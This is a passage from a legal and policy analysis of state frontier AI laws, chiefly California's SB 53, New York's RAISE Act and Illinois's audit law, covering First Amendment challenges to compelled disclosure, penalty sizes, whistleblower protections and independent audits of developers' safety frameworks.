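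SB 53's most useful additions are probably its other duties. As *Macquarie* shows, a law against misleading statements does little against a company that says nothing. SB 53 requires large developers to say something about their assessments each time they release a frontier model. It also holds them to the promises in their frameworks. Florida alleges that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI systems but provided only 1 or 2 percent. A broken promise usually isn't a lie under general deception law if the company meant to keep it when it made it. But if a large developer put such a pledge in its framework, SB 53 would require it to follow the pledge or publicly change it, whatever it originally intended.

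The truthfulness duty itself still applies mainly when what a company says differs from what it knows. A company that doesn't know how risky its model is can violate the duty only if its statement implies that it has looked into the risk. "We judge the risk to be low" implies this, while "We have not tested whether this model can help make a pathogen" does not.

Florida's request for an injunction has the same limit. Uthmeier wrote that OpenAI and Altman "admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works". An open admission is a poor basis for a claim of deception because it discloses what the company doesn't know. Uthmeier used it to argue that ChatGPT is an "unacceptably risky product", a claim about danger that would be just as serious if OpenAI had never misled anyone.

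## X Corp., NetChoice and xAI against California: how much disclosure a state may compel

SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and summarize their risk assessments, and the First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech. Since 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has ruled against all or part of four California disclosure laws. The judges objected mainly to making companies express opinions, and were more willing to let the state demand facts. On that basis, most of SB 53 would probably survive a challenge, but the requirement to summarize catastrophic-risk assessments is vulnerable.

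### Three tests for compelled speech

A law that tells a company what to say changes the content of its speech, so courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest, and few laws pass this test.

Commercial speech gets less protection. Its core is speech that proposes a sale, but in close cases courts also consider whether it is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws on commercial speech. The state needs only a substantial interest, but the law must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary.

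The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without adding that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose those costs in such ads. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel a commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as it reasonably relates to a substantial state interest and does not unduly burden the company.

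*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that *Zauderer* has become less dependable. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices about abortion services because the subject was controversial. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, partly because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so California could not count on *Zauderer* to protect SB 53.

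### X Corp. v. Bonta: reports on content moderation

California's Assembly Bill 587, enacted in 2022, applied to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Twice a year, each company had to tell the Attorney General whether its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, the distribution of drugs. It also had to provide any definitions, describe its policies on these categories and report how many posts it had flagged and acted on. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

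X Corp., the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter, asked a court to block the law. A district judge applied *Zauderer* and refused, reasoning that the reports only identified policies companies already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024).

The appeals judges accepted that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, but they did not treat its opinions about those policies, or its reasons for them, as commercial. A company that reports how it defines hate speech reveals its view on a contested political question. California pointed out that a company without a definition did not have to adopt one. The judges still considered the reports noncommercial, because choosing not to define hate speech also conveys a position. They applied strict scrutiny, which California did not claim the law could survive, and ordered a preliminary injunction,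 which blocks a law while the case continues. They left open whether a state may require platforms to publish their terms and describe in general how they enforce them.

### NetChoice v. Bonta: assessments of risks to children

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, also from 2022, required online businesses to assess each service that children were likely to use. A business had to consider eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to harmful content. It then had to document the risks and plan how to reduce or eliminate them before children used the service. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect.

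In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against the assessments. The court applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to give opinions on what might harm children and then shield children from that material, which made them censors for the state. California could have encouraged voluntary content filters instead. The assessments were confidential, but the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the compelled speech.

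Part of the opinion helps defenders of SB 53. The judges contrasted the assessments with a California privacy rule that makes large businesses count and disclose consumers' requests about their data. They also wrote that requiring businesses to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" from their services "might not create a problem". They objected to the particular risk the Act made businesses assess, that children would encounter speech the state disfavored.

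When the case returned to the same judges, the Ninth Circuit left the assessments blocked but lifted the injunction against the Act as a whole (*Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). NetChoice had not shown the full range of businesses and activities the Act covered. Anyone challenging SB 53 as a whole would have to build a similar record.

### xAI v. Bonta: summaries of training data

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data since January 1, 2026. The summaries must include the sources and approximate size of the data and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued the state. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the company claims that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets and compels its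 speech.

On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. In a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because the summaries it requires help people choose between models. xAI had argued that the law's real purpose was to root out certain kinds of bias in training data. Bernal found nothing in the statute that requires disclosures about bias.

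The judge was inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found it too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary. He cautioned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

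xAI appealed. California's brief called the summaries "classic commercial speech", as MLex reported in *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At the hearing on November 18, the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's request, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

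A victory for California would help SB 53, but AB 2013 is easier to defend than SB 53 because it concerns facts about the past. Those facts can still be hard to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders can rarely verify a description of training data by observing the finished model.

### The climate disclosure ruling

On November 9, nine days before xAI's hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided a case about disclosures that more closely resemble SB 53's risk summaries. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the two climate laws at issue. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would require companies with more than $500 million to report every two years on their financial risks from climate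 change.

The judges voted two to one to let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. These figures are facts about a company's operations that matter to investors, so the judges treated them as commercial speech, and the requirement survived intermediate scrutiny. The judges ruled against requiring companies to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other outsiders, which they considered too loosely connected to a company's own business.

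The Ninth Circuit also ruled against SB 261. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the court found that the law compels predictive and subjective judgments about climate risk, business strategy and future operations. It treated those judgments as noncommercial speech and found that the law failed strict scrutiny. The dissenting judge would have blocked all of SB 253 as well. Further review could change the result.

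### Publishing a framework

California's best argument for the framework requirement is that a framework describes how a company runs its own business and manages a product it sells. Under *X Corp.*, existing policies may be commercial speech. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and does not have to endorse any official view of how dangerous AI is. Framework topics such as protecting model weights from theft are far less politically charged than hate speech.

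A challenger could answer that AB 587 at least let a platform report that it had no policy, whereas SB 53 makes a large developer write one. The developer must organize it around ten topics and the state's definition of catastrophic risk. In *X Corp.*, the judges objected to making companies recast their practices in language the state had prescribed. A developer that considers AI catastrophes a fantasy would still have to publish thresholds for them. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

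California probably has the better argument on most of the ten topics. The threshold requirement is the most vulnerable to challenge, but a developer can soften even that by writing that it doubts the risk before describing what it would do if a model reached a threshold.

The duty to follow the framework is easier to defend because it mostly governs testing, security and staffing. In *NetChoice*, the trial judge treated a duty to enforce published policies as a regulation of speech, but only because she took those policies to be about content moderation. A framework that commits a developer to making its model refuse certain requests would be closer to a content moderation policy.

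### Summarizing risk assessments

A risk summary can state facts about a test, such as "The model completed two of nine steps," which are much like emissions figures. It can also include judgments, such as the prediction that "The risk of catastrophic harm is low," which resembles the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled against.

California could argue that SB 53 requires a developer only to describe the assessments it carried out, under its own framework, on a model it is offering to customers. Customers have reason to care whether that model might cause a disaster. *NetChoice* left room for disclosures about product risks, and a state can aim to prevent mass deaths without disfavoring anyone's ideas.

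The challenger would reply that the statute calls for assessments of *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as foreseeable and material. Such an assessment is a forecast that depends on what other people will do with the model, just as some of the emissions in the climate case depended on suppliers and customers. *X Corp.* weakens California's reply that the developer is only reporting judgments it has already made, because the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about existing policies.

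The challenger could take the argument further when the danger is that a model will explain how to make a weapon, because the developer would then be assessing the risk that users receive certain information. That resembles the risk of harmful content in *NetChoice*. California could give the strong answer that it is concerned with the deaths that might follow, and that SB 53 excludes information already publicly accessible in a similar form. It would hardly need this answer for cyberattacks that a model carries out itself.

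The confidential internal-use summaries are harder to defend as commercial speech. No customer reads them, so they can't help anyone choose a model, and *NetChoice* shows that keeping a disclosure confidential does not exempt it from First Amendment scrutiny. California would have to rely more on its interest in learning about dangers early enough to prepare for them. Reports of critical safety incidents are easier to defend because they mainly describe events that have already happened.

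A court could let California require test results in the public summaries but not overall judgments of risk. In the pathogen example, the state could then compel the developer to disclose that its testers worked for two weeks and did no fine-tuning, but not to say whether the risk was low. Readers might learn more from those two facts than from the judgment, but SB 53 does not specifically require either fact.

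New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so these rulings do not bind its federal courts. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied *Zauderer* to calorie counts on restaurant menus in 2009, which suggests it would be receptive to a disclosure rule limited to facts.

If a court blocked the public summaries entirely, the truthfulness duty would be much weaker, because a large developer could comply with it at each release by saying nothing about its assessments, as smaller frontier developers already can.

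### Banning misleading statements

The truthfulness duty restricts speech instead of compelling it. Misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection, so California's position is strong for statements that help sell a model. A developer that falsely writes in a launch post that it ran every test in its framework is making an ordinary false claim about its product.

An interview is harder to classify. A chief executive might tell a journalist, "The idea of AI killing thousands of people is science fiction, and our next model won't change that." The remark is about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, so subdivision (e) appears to cover it. But it is not an advertisement and contributes to a public debate.

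The challenger would ask for strict scrutiny because the law singles out a subject. It could cite *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. Most of the justices thought falsehood alone does not put speech outside the First Amendment. SB 53 does not require proof that anyone relied on a statement or was harmed by it. A court would also have to decide whether an opinion on a disputed scientific question was reasonable, and executives might stop discussing the subject to avoid the risk.

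California could point to the good-faith exception and argue that the executive has an economic motive and mentioned a particular product. The duty covers exaggerated alarm as well as exaggerated reassurance, so it does not favor one side of the debate.

A court could avoid much of the problem by applying the prohibition only to statements that assert or imply facts about the developer's own models and practices. The prohibition would then cover a claim such as "we tested the next model and it cannot help anyone make a weapon", but not the executive's general forecast. This narrower reading seems more likely than a ruling that strikes down the whole prohibition. To win such a ruling, a challenger would have to show that the unconstitutional applications, such as some interviews, substantially outweigh the valid ones, such as false claims in system cards. A developer would have a better chance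 if it waited until the state sued it over a particular opinion.

### Would a safety showing raise fewer speech problems?

A safety showing might seem easier to defend than a disclosure law because it regulates conduct, the release of a product. Courts allow a law to compel speech that is plainly incidental to regulating conduct. A drug company has to give the FDA many opinions about a new drug's safety, but the FDA uses them to decide whether the company may sell the drug. A regulator would use an AI developer's submission in the same way, to decide whether the developer may release its model.

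*NetChoice* limits this argument. The judges looked at the primary effect of the assessment requirement and held that a state cannot protect a speech requirement by bundling it with rules about conduct. Under that approach, a law prohibiting release until the developer met a safety standard would fare better than a bare duty to write an assessment, because any assessment would then support a decision about conduct.

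But a model, unlike a drug, produces text, and publishing its weights resembles publishing software, which some courts have treated as speech. If releasing a model is speech, requiring the developer to satisfy the state first could be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it occurs, and courts are especially hostile to those. If the safety showing depended on the model refusing certain requests, the state would also be judging what text the model may produce, which is close to the censorship that troubled the judges in *NetChoice*. SB 53 avoids both problems because it leaves the developer free to release the model.

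A safety showing would therefore reduce the problem of compelled opinions but could create a more serious one. Duties to run tests, secure model weights and keep records carry less risk of either problem. In *NetChoice*, the judges found a duty to collect, retain and disclose purely factual information far less problematic. On that reasoning, the duty to keep detailed test records, which New York removed from the RAISE Act, would have been easier to defend than the risk summaries that both states still require.

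### Lawsuits, the executive order and Congress

Sokhansanj and Arnold's June 2026 review of the constitutional questions discussed both SB 53 and the RAISE Act but mentioned no suit against either, though someone may have sued since. Two of the largest developers had little reason to sue, since Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI asked California to strengthen it. Without suing first, a developer can still raise the First Amendment as a defense if a state accuses it of a violation.

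In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. It did not repeal or suspend SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, write that federal authorities generally cannot override these state laws without an act of Congress. The task force would have to persuade a judge, and its First Amendment arguments would face the same distinction between facts and opinions as a developer's.

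In November 2026, New York was registering developers and California's governor was planning to strengthen SB 53, so neither state was acting as though Congress had overridden its law. Congress had at least two relevant bills before it that year. The FRONTIER Act would provide for licensed private assessors, and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure rules for training data. If Congress passed either bill, its effect on the state laws would depend on any preemption language in the final text and on whether a developer could comply with both federal and state law. The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a federal law requiring developers to publish their opinions about catastrophic risk could face the same challenge as SB 53.

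## Illinois's audit law: who checks the statements and what a violation costs

Even if courts uphold SB 53 and the RAISE Act in full, developers will have little reason to obey them if penalties are small or nobody can detect violations. The attorneys general of California and New York can seek penalties for false statements, but they rely mostly on employees and outsiders to find them. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a third law with much the same duties. It will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

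### What a violation costs

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Its text in AGORA lists four kinds of violation: failing to publish or send a required document, breaching the truthfulness duty, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to comply with the framework. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, penalizes the same four failures, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

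Both penalty clauses cover only "a large frontier developer." Neither Act sets a penalty for breaking the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, such as a startup with $80 million of revenue.

The startup might still face consequences under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General sue over business practices that violate another statute, so a court might order the startup to correct a false statement and pay up to $2,500 per violation. The startup could argue that the Legislature chose not to penalize companies of its size. No court appears to have decided the question.

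Outsiders may not know which companies the state can penalize. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. Yet Anthropic had already published a compliance framework that followed SB 53 closely. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and private companies generally don't have to publish their revenue. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions.

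### Counting violations

Neither Act defines what counts as one violation. Suppose a large developer's framework promises a four-week pathogen test before every release. The developer releases three models, skips the test each time, and writes in each system card that it followed its framework. The state could count three failures to comply and three misleading statements. The maximum penalty in California would then be $6 million. In New York it would be $16 million if every violation after the first counts as a later one, but it might be $6 million if a violation counts as "subsequent" only after a court has penalized an earlier one.

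Both Acts list false statements and failures to comply separately, so the developer would have a weak argument that each false sentence merely repeats the failure it conceals. The state might try to count each day that a false sentence stays online as a separate violation. But the RAISE Act sets a daily penalty of $1,000 for a missing disclosure statement, which suggests that New York's legislature wrote daily penalties where it wanted them. California's AB 587, the social media law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, also had a daily penalty, but SB 53 has none.

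An earlier version of SB 53 graded violations by knowledge and danger. Under amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in July 2025, the maximum depended on whether the developer knew of the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe:

- neither: $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation and pay nothing;
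- one of the two: $100,000;
- both: $1 million for a first violation and $10 million for later ones.

The enacted law has a single maximum of $1 million. This is a tenth of the old maximum for a developer that repeatedly and knowingly endangers people, but ten times the old maximum for a careless misstatement that puts people at risk and a hundred times the old maximum for an innocent late filing. A court would presumably impose much less than $1 million for a late filing, since the amount depends on severity. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that a paperwork error could cost $1 million, according to a later analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, which the Act does not give.

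### Is $1 million enough?

A developer with $40 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, about every 13 minutes. Under its AI Act, the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For this developer, 3 percent would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum.

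The earlier American bills also set higher penalties. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a training run that used $1 billion of computing could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly committee. The final text cut both figures by 90 percent.

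A violation can also earn a developer more than the maximum penalty. Suppose the $40 billion developer skips its promised tests, releases a model a week early and gains 1 percent of a week's revenue, or about $7.7 million. If it also claims to have run the tests, the broken promise and the false statement could cost it $2 million in California. The developer would still profit even if it was certain to be caught. With a one-in-five chance of paying the maximum, its expected penalty would be $400,000.

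Defenders of the penalties can reply that a violation has consequences beyond the fine. A finding that a developer lied about safety could drive away customers and employees. People injured by a model can sue under other laws and demand internal records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Damages in those suits are not limited to $1 million, and a false statement about testing could help the plaintiffs prove the company was careless.

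A developer whose false statement becomes public does face these consequences. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, attracted national coverage although no state had announced a penalty. But a developer that expects nobody to find out has little reason to worry about its reputation, and injury suits usually begin after somebody has been hurt. Raising the chance of discovery may therefore deter well-hidden lies more than raising the fine would.

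### Who could discover a false statement?

Anyone can check a developer's system card for contradictions with its framework, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. Independent researchers can test a released model and may find that it does something its developer said it could not. State officials can compare the public documents with the confidential internal-use summaries. Outside evaluators may see an unreleased model, but the developer decides what access they get and can restrict what they publish.

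None of these people is likely to discover a false claim about how the developer tested its model. If a system card says pathogen tests lasted four weeks when they lasted two, and the model never helps anyone make a pathogen, outsiders will see nothing that contradicts the card. The testers, their managers and perhaps a few colleagues know, so SB 53 depends heavily on employees to expose such claims.

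### Who can safely report a developer?

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" for reporting either a violation of the Act's transparency rules (which include the truthfulness duty) or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and may take it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

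A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI notes that this could mean only the specialists on a company's safety team or could include anyone responsible for information security. The text gives some support to the broad reading, because the whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of model weights if it causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt.

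The narrow class of protected employees matters less for false statements, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government. A materially misleading system card now violates the law, so a programmer outside the safety team who learns that the card exaggerates the tests is protected when reporting it to the government.

Suppose instead that the developer openly admits it hasn't tested the model for pathogen risks, and the programmer believes the model could help someone kill thousands of people. If the company has kept every promise in its framework, she may have no violation to report. Unless she is a covered employee, and most staff are not, SB 53 protects her only for reporting a violation, not for reporting the danger itself.

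Contractors have even less protection. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have protected freelancers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, and barred developers from using contracts to stop outside risk assessors from going to the authorities. Legislators removed contractors before passing the bill, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that outside evaluators are not protected either. Developers often use contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so some of the people most likely to notice a false claim about testing are among the least protected.

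*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized these late changes. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still credited SB 53 with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights. Business groups thought the rules unnecessary because California law already protected whistleblowers, and found "specific and substantial danger" too subjective. *More on SB 53*, from the newsletter Out of Control, also warned of serious side effects.

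The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it protects contractors and covers reports of significant danger to even one person, whereas a covered employee in California must point to a risk that meets SB 53's catastrophic threshold.

#### The burden of proof in retaliation suits

SB 53 expressly puts a burden of proof on developers only in retaliation suits. Suppose a tester reports in March that a system card exaggerates the pathogen tests, and the developer dismisses her in April. She first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A February layoff list that included her name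 might be enough.

A careful developer will therefore document its personnel decisions. SB 53 gives the developer no comparable reason to document its tests, because it is unsettled who must prove that a statement about those tests was reasonable.

If the tester wins, the court can award her attorney's fees and order the developer to stop retaliating. An appeal does not suspend that order. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI calls "meagre".

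#### Reporting inside the company

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer has to update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is harder to show. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still lose a retaliation suit under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

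The channel may help enforce the truthfulness duty because it creates a record of what the company's leaders knew. If the directors learn in June that the pathogen tests lasted two weeks, the company can hardly claim good faith when it writes "four weeks" in July.

### What the state can investigate

SB 53 gives OES no express power to inspect a developer's models, demand its test records or fine it. Under the Act, the office can make rules only about which federal reporting requirements can replace California's. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior.

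The Act lets the Attorney General sue but adds no investigative powers, so he has to rely on general law. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, issue subpoenas in investigations within their authority without first proving a violation. The truthfulness duty makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk a violation, so an Attorney General who doubts a system card can demand the test logs to check its accuracy. But if a developer has openly said that it ran no tests, there may be no violation to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act in such a case, even if a whistleblower has reported a catastrophic risk.

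Investigations also need staff. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that enforcement could cost California's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if the department hired people for the work, and that OES might need a few million dollars a year. Both amounts would come from the state's general budget, while New York charges large developers for the cost of its new office.

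### What Illinois's auditors will test

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the final RAISE Act. The same four failures carry the same penalties as in New York, $1 million and $3 million, and again only the Attorney General can enforce the law. The main difference is the annual audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

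According to a guide in the National Law Review (2026), Illinois's ban on misleading statements takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the requirements for a framework, transparency reports, incident reports and audits follow on January 1, 2028. During 2027, Illinois will therefore prohibit false claims about compliance with a framework that it does not yet require. The ban will still matter because California and New York require large developers to have a framework.

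According to a second guide in the National Law Review (2026), the auditor must evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and assess its internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow the rules. For example, a company might require a named manager to confirm that every promised test is finished before a model's release. An auditor who finds that nobody has this job can report the weakness before it leads to a missed test.

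To comply with the Act, a developer must also follow its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run four weeks of pathogen tests with fine-tuning, but its testers stop after two weeks and do no fine-tuning. An auditor who asks for the logs will find the discrepancy even if no employee has complained. If there are no logs, the auditor can't confirm that the developer complied, so the audit gives developers a reason to keep records that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. But if the developer promises only "appropriate evaluations", the auditor may well accept the same two weeks of tests as compliance.

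The auditor should also check the developer's statements, since the Act prohibits misleading ones. This means comparing the system card with the results it is based on. Neither California nor New York law assigns this task to anyone outside the company.

However, a favorable audit would not rule out a violation. The auditor evaluates *substantial* compliance and could excuse one missed test among fifty, but missing that test could still be a violation with its own penalty. An annual audit may also come many months after a model's release, when the developer may have already replaced the model.

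### Who sees the report, and who chooses the auditor

The developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The two guides differ on whether the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted report or the full one. If officials see only the redacted version, they can't easily tell whether the developer removed a real secret or an embarrassing finding.

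Officials in other states can read whatever the developer posts. If the company uses one framework everywhere, an Illinois audit that finds a skipped test also gives California and New York evidence of a violation. The three states' penalties for a first violation could total $3 million. The audit report would also make it hard for the developer to claim later, in good faith, that it had followed its framework.

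Illinois penalizes a developer that fails to obtain an audit, but a $1 million penalty might cost a very large company less than publishing a damaging report. The company would still have to explain to its customers why it had broken the law.

Auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and be independent and free of financial conflicts. These requirements may be hard to meet together, because many people with the right expertise have worked for a large developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. The developer also chooses its auditor, so a firm that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

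Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing its accounts, which turned out to be fraudulent. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect the auditors. A rule against financial conflicts can do the job of the ban, but someone still has to check the auditors' work.

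Two California bills addressed parts of this problem. The 2025 draft of Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) called for AI auditors to enroll with the state and for the public to have a way to report their misconduct. Such a register could help expose dishonest auditors, but it would not increase the number of qualified ones. The 2025 draft of Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) proposed that the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models receive some protection in injury lawsuits. The certifiers would have to judge how well a developer had reduced its models' risks. This is closer to a safety showing than a compliance audit is, but certification would have been voluntary.

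### The audit California dropped

SB 53 briefly contained an audit duty of its own. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added it in July 2025, arguing that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves without independent oversight. Critics had warned that AI auditing was immature and lacked standards, so the committee delayed the duty until 2030. It also argued that a legal requirement would help the market for auditors grow. Legislators removed the duty in the amendments of September 5, 2025.

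| | SB 53's dropped audit | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 2030 | 2028 |
| Main subject | Substantial compliance with the developer's safety protocol | Substantial compliance with the Act, and internal controls |
| Required expertise | Corporate compliance and the technical safety of foundation models | Safety of frontier models |
| What the public sees | Anonymized, aggregated information in the Attorney General's annual report | A summary and a redacted report for each developer |

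Illinois's audit is broader, starts earlier and gives the public much more information. The California version was stronger in one respect, because the auditor also had to identify any part of the protocol that was too unclear to judge whether the developer had complied. Neither National Law Review guide mentions a similar test in Illinois. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor applying this test might have flagged the disputed clause before anyone had to decide what it meant. The test would also have discouraged vague promises, since a developer that promised only "appropriate evaluations" would have risked a finding that nobody could check its compliance.

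The dropped California text would also have given auditors a right to see all the materials reasonably necessary for their work. In effect, it would have put them under a truthfulness duty too, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for knowingly misstating or omitting a material fact.

### Following a framework and having a safe model

A compliance audit can establish that a developer ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised, and that it described both accurately. For the model to be safe, the tests must also be able to reveal the danger, the thresholds must be low enough, and the safeguards must work. SB 315 follows SB 53 in letting developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a weak framework.

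A rough calculation shows how much an audit can add. Suppose 10 percent of new models can help an amateur make a pathogen, and a developer's test detects this ability in 60 percent of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. The developer says it ran the test and found nothing, but outsiders think there is a 20 percent chance that it skipped the test and would have reported the same thing anyway. On these assumptions, the chance that the model has the ability is about 5.5 percent.

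If an auditor confirms that the developer ran the test, the chance falls to about 4.3 percent. The audit removes the doubt about the developer's honesty, but the test still misses four in ten dangerous models. Replacing the test with a better one would help much more than confirming that it was run. If the developer had run a test that detects the ability 95 percent of the time, the chance would be about 0.6 percent.

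The audit would be more useful if outsiders trusted the developer less. If they thought it had probably invented its results, an auditor's confirmation would change their estimate considerably. But even a perfectly honest developer could not get that estimate below 4.3 percent with this test.

Going further would require someone to judge the framework itself, as the licensed assessors proposed in the federal FRONTIER Act would do for the largest developers. Because the bill would also set a uniform national standard, it could displace Illinois's audits before they begin, depending on its final wording.
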